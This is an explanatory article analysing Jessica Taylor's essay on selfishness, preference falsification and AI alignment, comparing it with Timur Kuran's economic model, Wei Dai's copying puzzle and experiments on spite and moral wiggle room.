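# Selfishness, preference falsification and "human values": Jessica Taylor's essay and Wei Dai's earlier model

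## The essay and the meaning of preference falsification

Jessica Taylor published the essay "Selfishness, preference falsification, and AI alignment" on 28 October 2021 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence. Taylor argues that human values are partly selfish, because people want things for their own lives, bodies and social positions, and that an account of "human values" that omits this is wrong. She thinks many people hide these wants under social pressure, sometimes so thoroughly that they are no longer aware of them. She concludes that people in that condition probably can't build an AI that serves human values, because they aren't working from any values of their own.

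From 2015 to 2017, Taylor was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make very powerful AI safe. Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, did not contribute to the essay, but his 2009 model of a divided mind raises a closely related question.

Twelve days before the essay, Taylor published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a long and mostly unhappy account of that job and the circle around it. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a sister organisation that ran workshops. Taylor had chosen MIRI over a better-paid offer from Google, and at first she enjoyed the research a great deal. In 2017, a belief spread that human-level AI might be only five to fifteen years off, and MIRI became secretive. Managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged Taylor from publishing a blog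 post about when AI might arrive, arguing that discussing it openly could bring the danger closer. She says she experienced what the psychologist Jennifer Freyd calls betrayal blindness, in which people hide from themselves the evidence that their institution has betrayed them.

This is one person's recollection from several years later, and it can't show how common the experience was, but it explains a lot about the essay. In the essay, Taylor says she had been doing her research in order not to be bad, or not to look bad, which meant trying to appear to serve somebody else's goals.

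### What an aligned AI is supposed to serve

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want or value. Taylor often uses an older term, "friendly AI", for a powerful AI whose goals match human values. Both require someone to say what people value. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the phrase "human values" is notoriously imprecise, and a prominent way to make it precise is to define values as preferences, an approach AI researchers adopted from rational choice theory and statistics.

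The usual tool for this is a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Say someone scores dinner at a Thai restaurant at 5, dinner at the pub at 3 and staying at home at 0. An AI acting for this person would book the Thai restaurant. But if there were only a 50% chance of getting a table there, and the person would otherwise stay at home, the average score for trying would be 2.5, so the AI should choose the pub. Taylor uses "the human utility function" to mean something like this, but covering every way the future could go.

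Our diner might say "Thai" because they like Thai food, which makes it an intrinsic preference, something wanted for its own sake. Or they might say it because their boss loves Thai food, in which case an AI that took the answer at face value would serve the boss's tastes. If many stated preferences are like this, an AI that learns its scores from them will learn the wrong ones, however well it is engineered.

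### Kuran's definition

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987). He modelled a society that settles policy by open voting while pressure groups compete for support. People in the model care about what they privately favour and how others will treat them for saying it, and they get some satisfaction from being honest. Their private preference is what they would express in a secret ballot. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification*, Kuran defines the term as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference".

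In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) he put the trade-off into a formula:

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is a person's private position on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is the position they declare. R is the reputational benefit of declaring y, and it grows with the size of the camp they join because its members give each other company and support. N is the benefit they get from integrity, which is highest when y equals x and falls as the two move apart. People falsify their preferences when they gain more in R than they lose in N.

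In an invented example, ten people meet to discuss a plan that eight of them privately oppose. Each person gets one point for every colleague who takes the same side aloud. An opponent who praises the plan loses integrity points: 8 each for the two who feel most strongly, 6 for the third, 4 for the fourth, and 2 each for the other four. If everyone else praises the plan, even the strongest opponents do better by joining in, because they gain nine points and lose eight, while a lone critic gets nothing. So all ten praise the plan, even though a secret ballot would go eight to two against it.

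Now suppose one of the two strongest opponents learns something that makes the plan look even worse, and their cost of praising it rises from 8 to 10.

| Next opponent to decide | Cost of praising | Others already criticising | Points for praising | Points for criticising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Second | 8 | 1 | 8 − 8 = 0 | 1 |
| Third | 6 | 2 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 2 |
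| Fourth | 4 | 3 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 |
| Fifth | 2 | 4 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 4 |

The last three opponents follow. The two people who liked the plan all along now face eight critics, and they will condemn it too unless lying itself loses them seven points or more. The meeting then goes from unanimous praise to unanimous criticism without anyone changing their private opinion.

Kuran's formula leaves out what people stand to gain or lose from the policy itself, since one voice in a whole society won't decide the outcome. That is reasonable for a country but pretty dubious for ten people round a table, where one objection might well stop the plan. Kuran built the model to explain revolutions. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates the following spring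 that the Shah would survive. Kuran's explanation is that people who come to dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so nobody, including the opposition, knows how much support it has. The integrity term helps explain why some of the Shah's supporters stuck with him at great risk even after he had lost, which they would not have done if people only followed rewards.

Experimental evidence also supports the meeting scenario. *Living a Lie* (Duffy and Lafky, 2018) tested a model in which private opinion shifts over time and people choose between honesty and fitting in. Subjects kept conforming to the old majority view after most of the group had stopped privately holding it, because they didn't know how many others' views had changed.

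Kuran's definition excludes several similar behaviours. A doctor who keeps bad news from a dying patient is lying out of kindness, not concealing a wish. A voter who picks candidate B in a secret ballot because her favourite, A, can't win is voting strategically, with nobody there to please or fear. Someone who stays silent in a meeting is censoring himself, whereas falsification requires a performance, such as false praise. Weakness of will doesn't count either, since a smoker who says he wants to quit and then lights up may be reporting his wish honestly. Self-deception is also excluded, because people who deceive themselves have lost track of what they want, while Kuran's falsifier still knows.

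This last point matters most for reading Taylor. In an August 2024 conversation with Yascha Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran's examples included a gay man who stays in the closet and a Jew in Spain who pretends to be Christian for fear of the Inquisition. Both know what they are hiding. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, likewise read Kuran as holding that falsifiers know they affirm contradictory preferences in front of different audiences.

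### How Taylor widens the term

Taylor never names Kuran in the essay. She starts from the observation that people often report preferences they don't act on, and that social factors often affect those reports. This treats action as a check on words, but Kuran doesn't trust actions either. In *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), he describes someone who joins a riot against the government. The person would evidently rather riot than not, but they may not want a new government. They may just think it's dangerous to stay out. So when people's words and actions conflict, you can't tell from the conflict alone which is fake.

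Taylor then lists what she calls intuition pumps for how common falsification is, including people who say they don't mind which restaurant they go to, people who say they want something but never find the motivation to pursue it, and people with persistent depression or a sense that nothing means anything. None of these is by itself preference falsification under Kuran's definition. The second example is ordinary weakness of will, and depression has many other possible causes. Taylor is describing a state in which people may no longer know what they want. She writes of people who "deeply falsify" their preferences, so this state can be called deep falsification.

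Taylor's clearest example is her own experience. In a conversation, her friend Ben Hoffman pointed out that she wasn't expressing coherent intentions. For a short while, she found herself stating simple likes, such as restaurants and looking at pretty things, and felt afraid as she did so. She thought that until then she had mostly been keeping herself ready to answer arbitrary questions, out of fear. She had not been knowingly holding back preferences until she could express them in private.

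Taylor's proposed mechanism starts out close to Kuran's. Someone under threat can comply by saying what the threatener wants to hear. But they can also hide the threat, sometimes even from their own consciousness, and then they no longer feel that they are complying. Her extreme example is the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the hero says after being tortured that he loves Big Brother. She calls this the ultimate act of preference falsification, and thinks nothing he says afterwards is credible evidence of what he wants.

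If the hero means what he says, he would vote for Big Brother even in a secret ballot, so Kuran would class him as a convert, not a falsifier. As Ross and Wang explain, Kuran allows that expressing a false preference can change the private one to match, after which there is no falsification left. To call the hero a falsifier, Taylor needs some standard for what he really wants other than what he would say in private, and her notion of intrinsic preferences has to supply it. Such a standard is much harder to apply than Kuran's, because a researcher can at least approximate a secret ballot with an anonymous survey, but a survey won't help if the respondents don't know what they really want.

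Part of the wider usage comes from Michelle Reilly, whom Taylor quotes at length and who also ties true preferences to evolutionary fitness. Reilly describes falsification as a reversal of sign, so that a person presents something good as bad or something bad as good. Kuran's scale also counts smaller lies, such as when someone who mildly likes a plan raves about it, which Reilly's definition would exclude. Reilly also says that each reversal tends to flip the signs of a person's other preferences. A commenter asked whether this means that anyone who says politically correct things must secretly hate chocolate. Taylor answered that the reversal might not affect every value but would affect quite a lot of them, especially those related to the first. Taylor's example was people who say that school is good because it reduces fertility.

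Kuran makes a milder version of this claim. To fake support for trade quotas convincingly, you also have to recite facts and arguments in their favour, and over time these lies impoverish what everyone else knows. But the damage he describes occurs mainly through public knowledge. He doesn't claim that one lie about quotas reverses the speaker's other wants, and Taylor's answer to the commenter illustrates such a spread but gives no evidence for it.

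A more basic doubt is whether deep falsification hides any real preference at all. Ross and Wang regard the purely private preference as an idealisation that is useful in a model. They think people learn to ascribe preferences to themselves much as they ascribe them to others, and that they do this in the company of others. They suggest that many members of far-right chat sites had no identifiable preferences about the sites' signature themes until the group gave them a setting in which to form some. They also discuss students who drink heavily because they think everyone else does. There may be no fact of the matter about whether such a student believes people ought to drink like that, since nothing has ever required her to have a view. They conjecture that lacking a preference in this way is at least as common as preference falsification.

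A diner who says "anywhere's fine" may be suppressing a preference, or may never have thought about it. Taylor finds the answer suspicious because different choices would lead to pretty different evenings, so the diner ought to care. That's a decent argument that the diner would enjoy one restaurant more than another, but it doesn't show that they had formed a preference and then suppressed it.

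## Individual, collective and selfish values

If people can lose track of what they want, anyone building an AI to serve them needs some idea of where to look for it. Taylor imagines aliens trying to work out what humans value. They could study individual people, or they could study collective codes, such as laws, religious rules and the internet's technical standards. They could also look for values that any mind would need to function, such as logical consistency. Taylor's intuition is that they would lose much less by studying individuals than by using either of the other sources.

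Taylor's example of a collective code is the exchange that opens a connection between two computers. One sends a message called a SYN packet, and the other has to answer with a SYN-ACK. Aliens could learn this rule perfectly and still not know what people love or fear, because engineers adopted it to let people send each other whatever they liked. Taylor thinks collective values mostly work this way, helping people with different aims get along without having to specify those aims.

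That's convincing for packets but less so for laws. Aliens who read a ban on cruelty to animals would learn something about what people value. Taylor grants that some important values are collective, and claims only that individual values contain more of the detail.

She also worries that "the common good" can end up referring only to itself. Suppose five committee members each score a plan, and each decides, out of public spirit, to write down the average of everyone's scores. They all follow this rule whether they all write 3 or all write 9, so the scores no longer depend on what anyone wants. If each member instead gives 10% weight to their own view and 90% to the average, the average score has to equal the average of their own views. So the committee needs members with views of their own, but those views needn't be selfish. A member who cares only about the local school would help determine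 the score just as well as one who wants a bigger office.

Values that any mind would need can't be what makes one AI good for people and another disastrous, because any powerful AI would look after them fairly well. Even a paperclip maximiser, the standard hypothetical AI that wants only to make more paperclips, would value consistency and working computers. This is a problem for the view of someone Taylor once met at a workshop, who thought a powerful AI should serve a purpose built into the universe, and human values only where they happened to agree with it.

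### From "my values" to selfish values

Words like "I", "here" and "now" are indexical, meaning that what they refer to depends on who says them, where and when. "My values" is indexical too, since it refers to different values when Alice says it than when Bob does. Taylor argues that "human values" is effectively indexical as well, in that we say "human" because we are the ones speaking. If octopuses had become intelligent and built computers first, their alignment researchers would be discussing "octopus values".

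This doesn't yet show that anyone is selfish. When Alice and Bob each say "my values", they refer to different people's values, but they can still want the same thing, such as an end to malaria. If each wants the last slice of cake, they are in conflict even though both could say "I want it". Taylor needs a separate argument that some human wants are like wanting the cake, and she gives two.

One reason people have selfish values is that brains sense and act locally. Nerves connect Alice's brain to her own gut, not Bob's, so it would be silly for her brain to care directly about his digestion as much as her own. Another reason is that brains evolved, so human values are to a significant extent the ones that helped people survive and reproduce. A brain that didn't work to keep itself fed would not have survived long.

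Both arguments make it very likely that some wants are selfish, but neither shows how many. People can want things they'll never sense, and one LessWrong commenter gave the example of caring how many ducks live on a pond near a childhood home. Evolution also favours caring for children and other relatives. Explaining where a want came from doesn't show that it deserves respect, either. Some philosophers use the evolutionary origins of values to challenge them, as Dale and Saad explain in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024). Taylor accepts that relying on evolved values somewhat resembles "might makes right", but she thinks this matters only to someone looking for values that would suit every possible mind.

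The duck example comes from the comments on an earlier post by Wei Dai, *Where do selfish values come from?*, which also starts from the observation that human values seem partly selfish. Another commenter saw no mystery, because people are connected only to their own nervous systems and so feel only their own pleasures and pains. Wei Dai replied that he had already considered this explanation and that it led to a problem. Suppose a man who cares only about pleasure he will feel himself is about to be copied. One copy will have to choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the man hopes that this copy will choose the two units. But the copy will care only about its own pleasure, so it will take the one. The man therefore has a reason to change his values before he is copied.

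Few people expect to be copied, but the case shows that people can have real selfish wants that they would choose to change. Wei Dai didn't know whether people should preserve their current selfish values or try to undo them. Taylor's point about nerves explains why such wants arise, but it doesn't answer his question.

### Yudkowsky's drowning child

Taylor says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had recently written about the need to represent partly selfish values instead of overwriting them with altruistic ones. She almost certainly means *Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child*, posted on LessWrong on 24 October 2021, four days before her essay. LessWrong lists her essay among the posts that link to his, and she mentions his point about the drowning child in her own comments.

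In Yudkowsky's fictional piece, a teacher tells a class the philosopher Peter Singer's story of an adult who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can save the child only by ruining expensive clothes. Everyone votes to jump in except Keltham, an unusually selfish boy, who would spend fifteen seconds undressing first. His classmates persuade him that he should jump straight in and bill the parents' insurance. When the teacher rules out insurance, he again says he would undress first, unless the child looked about to drown at that very moment.

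The teacher then takes Keltham's side, saying the other children were so busy showing how moral they were that they never considered undressing or asking for the money back. The teacher thinks the story sets two parts of a person against each other and lets the altruistic part "hammer down" the selfish one, when with a little thought the person might have found an option that suited both.

According to the teacher, these parts are not simply two terms in a utility function. An agent that values an apple 1% more than an orange, and gets a million choices between them, will take a million apples and no oranges, whereas people can't keep choosing the unselfish option and leave the selfish part with nothing. This argument works only if the millionth apple is worth as much as the first. If people tire of apples, maximizing an ordinary utility function also means taking some oranges, so Taylor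 can still describe a human utility function that includes selfish wants.

One commenter on *Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child* objected that people hammer down their altruistic parts far more often than their selfish ones, since many do almost nothing for strangers and few do almost nothing for themselves. *Both or Nothing*, a reply posted a week later, argued that no way of settling such conflicts is right in general, because the right way depends on the values a person uses to settle them. These are decent objections to the teacher's advice, but neither denies that people have a selfish part, which is all Taylor needs here. She goes further and says that purely altruistic preferences usually come from subtracting the selfish ones or redirecting them into altruism. A story about a classroom can't support that claim about how often people hide things.

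### Spite, teams and war

Taylor also prefers individual values because she thinks spite, meaning harming others at a loss to oneself, is mainly a trait of groups. She imagines 100 individuals competing for energy, each able to give up 1 unit to destroy 10 units of someone else's. An individual who does this ends up with less energy and a smaller share of the total.

The size of the group matters a lot here. If n competitors hold E units each, everyone starts with a share of 1/n. After one attack, the attacker has E − 1 and the total is nE − 11, so the attacker's share rises only if

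(E − 1)/(nE − 11) > 1/n

which simplifies to n < 11, whatever E is. With 100 units each, the shares are:

| Competitors | Attacker's share before | Attacker's share after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 52.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 20.2% |
| 11 | 9.09% | 9.09% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.991% |

Taylor then splits the 100 people into two teams of 50. When one member attacks the other team, the attacker's team ends up with slightly more than 50% of the total, but the attacker's own share still falls. A selfish member would rather a teammate did it, which is why Taylor describes a team that instructs its members to attack. If all 100 people attack and the damage falls evenly, everyone drops from 100 units to 89 and neither team gains anything. Taylor calls this "war" and concludes that collective values are more likely than individual ones to contain conflicts that nobody can reconcile.

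Her arithmetic is right for 100 individuals, but the table shows that individuals in small groups also gain by attacking, and people spend much of their lives in groups of fewer than eleven. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, derive a general condition for when harming rivals benefits the attacker. If the attacker loses 1 to make a rival lose 10, the condition gives the same cut-off of eleven. They call this kind of harm selfish, because the attacker gains from the weaker competition. A possible example is male fig wasps, which fight over females much harder when there are few males in the fig. True spite, which leaves the attacker worse off overall, can evolve only if the attacker targets less related individuals and so helps closer relatives. Spite does need something like sides, so it fits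 Taylor's view better.

People seem less spiteful than the table suggests. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), 346 people could pay to change the score of an anonymous partner, who was really a bot. Each point they paid raised or lowered the partner's score by three. When the two players had equal scores, paying to lower the partner's would have increased the payer's share, but only 8% did so, while 66% paid to raise it. Earlier experiments had found more spite, but in many of them harming someone was free or there was no way to help. The bonus at stake was at most 60 cents, so the study is weak evidence about serious rivalry.

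Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, tested the team version on 395 German football fans. Each fan could keep €40, spend it to help their own side, or spend it to help their side just as much while also taking money from the opposing group. Of these fans, 56% helped without harming and 23% chose to harm. In a second study, students who supported mainstream German parties faced supporters of the far-right NPD, and about half of those who spent their money chose to harm the other group. That fits Taylor's suspicion that shared ideals can turn people against each other, although the other half helped their side without doing harm.

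Other evidence goes against her. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* describes a contest game in which members of four Kenyan communities spent more fighting someone from their own ethnic group than someone from another. The difference was clear in spending on defence but not on attack. It held even between the Luo and the Kikuyu, who have a history of conflict.

A commenter on Taylor's essay disputed the war example, writing that wars are usually about getting land, plunder, taxes or trade routes, and that a warlord who burns all the peasants ruins himself. If soldiers join up to get what each of them wants, war can serve individual values that only a group can pursue. Taylor answered that trade is a far cheaper way to get resources, that the justifications for war are often ideological, and that countries keep fighting wars they no longer expect to win, as in Vietnam.

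Taylor had written that spite strategies were collective rather than individual, but now said that they work collectively and are encoded in individuals. Her example was a "green beard" gene, which makes its carriers recognise and favour each other. After reading an article on spite by Sarah Constantin, the commenter found Taylor's claim more plausible, but noted that spite seemed to occur between individuals too, and asked whether she would also throw out an individual's mean-spirited values. Her concession makes the question hard to avoid, because if spite is encoded in individuals, an AI that learns from individuals will pick it up. Taylor referred the commenter to another thread, about games that somebody has to lose.

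### Wants that need losers

The commenter in that thread asked whether it would make sense to build an AI aligned with both players in a chess game. People want status and sexual success, and one person can be on top only if somebody else is lower down. An AI could serve one person or one group, but it couldn't give everyone the top position. The commenter added that a truly impartial AI shouldn't be aligned with humans at all.

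Taylor answered with what she calls law-level preferences, or preferences about the rules under which everyone pursues their aims. A chess player wants to play by the rules and to win. A pigeon that knocks over the pieces isn't losing, because it isn't playing chess. Similarly, someone who wants to compete for partners also wants a world where such competition happens within certain limits. An AI could provide that world, much as a park manager keeps a habitat suitable for its animals.

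The commenter replied that this satisfies the wish to play but not the wish to win. They said the only fix would be to give people opponents who were secretly bots, so that a player could win 80% of the time, and that this seemed wrong in a very fundamental sense. Taylor agreed that either some opponents are fake or a lot of real people lose, and called this a mathematical constraint of playing against people like yourself. She added that people enjoy the possibility of losing, and sometimes losing itself.

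The commenter is right about the arithmetic. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, two players share exactly 1 per game whatever the AI does. But if each also gets 2 from playing a good game, the total is 5, and an AI can protect the other 4. It can also help people find different games, so that one person is the best chess player in town and another is the best baker. The objection therefore shows that an AI can't satisfy every want, but leaves open that one could make life much better for everybody. It is strongest for people who would give up almost anything for rank, and Taylor's reply offers them little.

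### Rules or a common good

Taylor also uses law-level preferences to explain how selfish people can live together. For example, a bidder at an auction wants the painting and also wants the auctioneer to sell it to the highest bidder. Kant's Categorical Imperative is roughly the rule that you should act only on principles you could want everyone to follow. Taylor reads it as a test of whether what people want for themselves is consistent with the rules they want. People who pass the test can pursue their own aims openly.

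The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, had already applied a similar idea to AI. He compared a future full of very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property, and Hanson thought a shared law mattered more than shared values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to him, agreed in the case of people who each want their own pleasures, but pointed out that an AI that wanted you to have yours would be far better than one that merely traded with you. The legal approach still has supporters, including Boeglin (2026), whose *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* proposes a "law-first" way of aligning AI. Taylor wants law too, but mainly as a limit on how people pursue their aims. On her account of collective codes, an AI that learned only the law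 would know what people may not do to each other but very little about what they want.

She prefers this arrangement to utilitarianism, which she says risks forcing everyone to optimise "the common good" and so hiding what they originally wanted. Whether utilitarianism has this effect depends on who is supposed to do the optimising. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) defines classical utilitarianism as the view that well-being is pleasure or happiness, the good is the sum of everyone's well-being, and acting rightly means maximising that sum. Selfish pleasures count in the sum like any others, so someone calculating it has good reason to find out about them.

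The calculation can go wrong when people are too considerate. Say Ann would get 10 from a comedy and 4 from a thriller, while Bob would get 3 and 7. The comedy wins by 13 to 11. But if Ann reports Bob's scores as her own, the thriller wins by 14 to 6, and together they get 11 instead of 13. For similar reasons, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, so a planner who took his advice would want Ann's selfish scores.

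Taylor's worry makes more sense when a group tells each member to want only the common good. Ann then has a reason to hide her taste for comedies, and perhaps in time to forget it. Utilitarianism doesn't require this, but a community that admires utilitarians may well encourage it. Communities built on rules can do the same. One of Taylor's examples of preference falsification is people who insist that sexual repression is good, which they usually learned from a moral code full of rules.

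## Whether people hide selfish preferences behind altruistic ones

A moral code or an admiring community can give people reasons to hide their selfish wants, but how many people do so is a separate question. Taylor thinks most do. She cites a podcast in which Michael Vassar estimates that most adults are radically falsifying their preferences. She also cites the writer Venkatesh Rao, who puts 80% of the population in a class he calls "losers", people who act defensively and make themselves hard to compare with others. Taylor gives no data for either figure. Her own evidence is a list of seven signs that falsification is common.

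### Taylor's seven signs

Three of the signs concern what people say they value. Stated values have changed between historical periods much more than human genes have, and a period's values are often very simple, such as maximising productivity. Adults' stated values are more specific to their culture than children's. People also say things evolutionary psychology wouldn't predict, such as that sexual repression is good.

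Learning could explain most of this. A child in Naples and a child in Osaka may both like sugar, but grow up to love espresso and green tea respectively. Neither is lying, since each will drink it even when alone. Circumstances also change faster than genes, so a farmer who praises thrift after a famine and a great-grandson who finds it dreary can both be sincere. And people's values sometimes change while their genes stay the same, as when someone gives up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse.

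Three more signs involve missing motivation: having no preference between restaurants, failing to pursue what you say you want, and feeling that life is meaningless. The restaurant case may be plain indifference. If one restaurant scores 7 and the other 6, but choosing between them takes 2 points' worth of thought and discussion, "anywhere's fine" is a sensible answer. For failures of motivation, Taylor offered a rival explanation in the comments. She expects people's wants to be inconsistent over time by default, because they are drawn more strongly to near things than to distant ones. So someone who never gets round to a distant goal may really want both that goal and the nearer things that distract from it. Depression can also reduce motivation without any social pressure.

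The last sign, schooling, is more a possible cause than a symptom. Taylor thinks schools train students to use language to please authority figures instead of speaking up for themselves. She adds that authority figures encourage students to show that their short-term wants are weak, which distorts what the students report. That's plausible, but Taylor's argument requires that students lose track of what they think. A student who praises an assigned book in an essay and complains about it at lunch still knows her own opinion.

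### Reilly's presumption

Reilly makes a much stronger claim based on inclusive fitness, a measure of how well someone passes on their genes, both through their own children and by helping relatives. If you profess a value that differs from what you think would have maximised your inclusive fitness in the environment where humans evolved, Reilly says that presumably you are lying, you are mistaken, or your culture has made you falsify a preference.

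The claim is very hard to test because the error can be a mistake about what maximises fitness. Suppose a man says he would rather solve chess problems than meet women. Even if he isn't lying and nobody has pressured him, Reilly can reply that he underrates how much a taste for puzzles helped his ancestors. It's hard to see what evidence he could give against her claim.

She also expects evolved preferences to be too coherent. Natural selection favoured particular tendencies that helped on average, such as a liking for sweet food, without having to give anyone a general desire for reproductive fitness. A commenter on the essay similarly described people's wants as adaptations that don't necessarily serve a coherent goal.

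Even specialists have trouble working out what fitness implies. *Evolutionary Psychology is Falsifiable* (2026) describes three hypotheses that researchers tested and refuted, including that male homosexuality evolved because gay men help their relatives and that women's preferences in men shift around ovulation. The paper counts these refutations in the field's favor because they show that its hypotheses can be proved wrong. But they also cast some doubt on Reilly's idea of using an ordinary person's guess about fitness to decide whether that person is sincere.

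Kuran's example of a closeted gay man is a bigger problem for Reilly's rule. The man falsifies his preferences by pretending to be interested in women, which seems roughly in line with fitness. The rule would make us suspect the desire he is hiding instead.

A later post, *Preference inversion*, suggests how threats might produce reversals like the ones Reilly describes. In some primate groups, a dominant male punishes weaker males for showing desire for the females. Since these animals have no language, the weaker males have to hide their desire by acting uninterested. The post concludes that threats can make humans internalise a false preference. But an animal that acts uninterested may still be interested, and you'd have to see how it behaves when the dominant male isn't around to find out.

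### Paying to leave unseen

Economists have run something like this test on people. They mostly use the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has to accept the result. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, gave 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University $10 each to divide with an anonymous student in the same room. On average the dividers offered $2.40. Then, before the recipients had heard about the game, the experimenters offered the dividers the option of taking $9 and leaving. If they did, the other student would get nothing and never learn there had been money to share.

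If people cared only about who gets how much, nobody would take the $9 and leave. A selfish person would do better to keep all $10, and a generous one to keep $9 and give away the last dollar. But 11 of the 40 students took the $9, as did 9 of 21 when the experimenters repeated the game some months later. Of the 43 students across both rounds who had planned to give something, 17 took the $9 instead.

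The dividers who took the $9 may have disliked the responsibility, or thought the experimenters wanted them to take the offer. To check, Dana and colleagues ran a private version with 24 more dividers, in which recipients would never hear about the game and would receive any gift as an additional payment with a thank-you note. Only one divider took the $9, so the wish to leave evidently depended on what the recipient would know.

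Dana and colleagues describe such people with a simple formula:

U = X − m − a|μ − m|

X is the money to divide, m is the gift, and μ is what the divider thinks the recipient expects. The number a measures how much the divider minds departing from that expectation. With $10 to divide and an expected gift of $5, the options score as follows:

| Value of a | Keep $10 | Give $5 | Leave with $9 | Best option |
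|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 5 | 9 | Keep $10 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 9 | Leave |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 9 | Leave |

If the person in the bottom row could not leave, they would give away half the money and appear fair, even though the formula gives no weight to the recipient's welfare.

Many of the real students were not like this. Anyone who plans to give more than a dollar purely to meet expectations would be better off leaving, yet 26 of the 43 intended givers stayed. In the private version, 13 of the 24 dividers gave something even though the recipient would never know that anyone had made a choice. The average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary version run alongside it, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

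So some of the generosity was falsification in Kuran's sense, but a good deal of it wasn't. The students who left probably also knew why they were leaving. Dana and colleagues compare them to someone who crosses the street to avoid a beggar. They also cite an experiment Samuel Gaertner published in 1973, in which a caller who sounded African American phoned white Americans, said he had spent his last dime on a wrong number, and asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to hang up before he could ask, but also more likely to help once he had asked.

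### Choosing not to know

Taylor's claim is about people who hide selfish wants from themselves, and a different experiment comes closer to testing it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, offered people a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for a partner, and $5 each. Most chose $5 each. A second group chose between $6 and $5 for themselves without knowing which option was better for the partner. Half the time the partner's amounts were the same as before, and half the time they were swapped, so that taking $6 gave the partner $5. Anyone in this group could find out which by clicking a button, for free.

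Someone who wanted a good outcome for both would click. If they look and then pick whatever is best for the partner, they average $5.50 and the partner gets $5. If they take the $6 without looking, the partner averages $3. Looking therefore costs them 50 cents on average and gains the partner $2. That is the same ratio as giving up $1 so that the partner gets $4 more, which most people do when they can see the amounts.

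About half of the participants didn't look. Two groups of researchers later repeated the experiment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that people might have skipped the button because clicking took effort, or because doing nothing felt less blameworthy. They had participants open one of two folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort, and made the choices anonymous even to themselves as experimenters. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, replaced the partner with a children's hospital and had each person choose both with the amounts hidden and with them shown. The table shows how many people took the $6 when doing so actually left the other side with $1.

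| Experiment | Amounts in plain view | Amounts hidden unless people looked |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 26% | 63% |
| Larson and Capra | 22% | 78% |
| Ahumada and colleagues | 17% | 55% |

The first two experiments were small. Larson and Capra recruited 54 students, half of whom only received money. Ahumada and colleagues analysed the choices of 213 people, which makes their experiment the most reliable of the three. The average effect across the whole literature is smaller. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people were shown the information.

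Larson and Capra's study is the best experimental support for Taylor's idea that people hide selfish wants from themselves. Everyone who opened the "do not reveal" folder took the $6, though nobody could have caught them if they had looked first and then taken it. They may have avoided looking to protect their opinion of themselves, and Vu and colleagues also report evidence that fits this explanation.

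The experiments seem to have found people with two wants, one selfish and one generous, who arrange not to notice when these conflict. It would be a mistake to conclude that only the selfish want was real. A person who didn't care about the partner at all could look at the amounts and take $6 without any discomfort, so not knowing is useful mainly to someone who would mind knowing. But only a dollar was at stake, and nobody has shown in this way that people lose track of what they want from a career or a marriage.

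Ahumada and colleagues also collected data on the chocolate question, whether falsifying one preference leads people to falsify others. Taylor called this "contagious lies applied to values" and expected it mainly among related preferences. Participants faced the hidden amounts and one of two other temptations. One was to treat a small risk that a charity wouldn't get its money as a reason not to donate. The other was to believe the worst of a partner before taking tokens from them.

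If lying about one value led people to lie about others, you'd expect people who used one excuse to use others as well. Ahumada and colleagues found no substantial link, and the weak link they found tended to be negative, although openly selfish people did tend to be selfish in both tasks. Two excuses for not giving are about as closely related as lies about values can be, so this counts somewhat against Taylor. It isn't decisive, because people may feel they can only get away with so many excuses in front of the same experimenter. A momentary excuse is also very different from a settled belief that school is good because it reduces fertility.

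### Generosity in disguise

Some students in the $9 experiment told the experimenters afterwards that one ought to keep all $10, and that others expected this. Dana and colleagues point out that such people might have preferred to share and kept the money reluctantly. That would also be falsification, but in the opposite direction from the one Taylor describes.

The psychologist Dale Miller proposes in *The norm of self-interest* (2001) that people in Western cultures often act and speak as though they care more about their material interests than they do, because they believe self-interest both is and ought to be a powerful motive. *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski 2022) describes the belief behind this norm, on Miller's account, as a widely accepted but pseudo-scientific folk theory.

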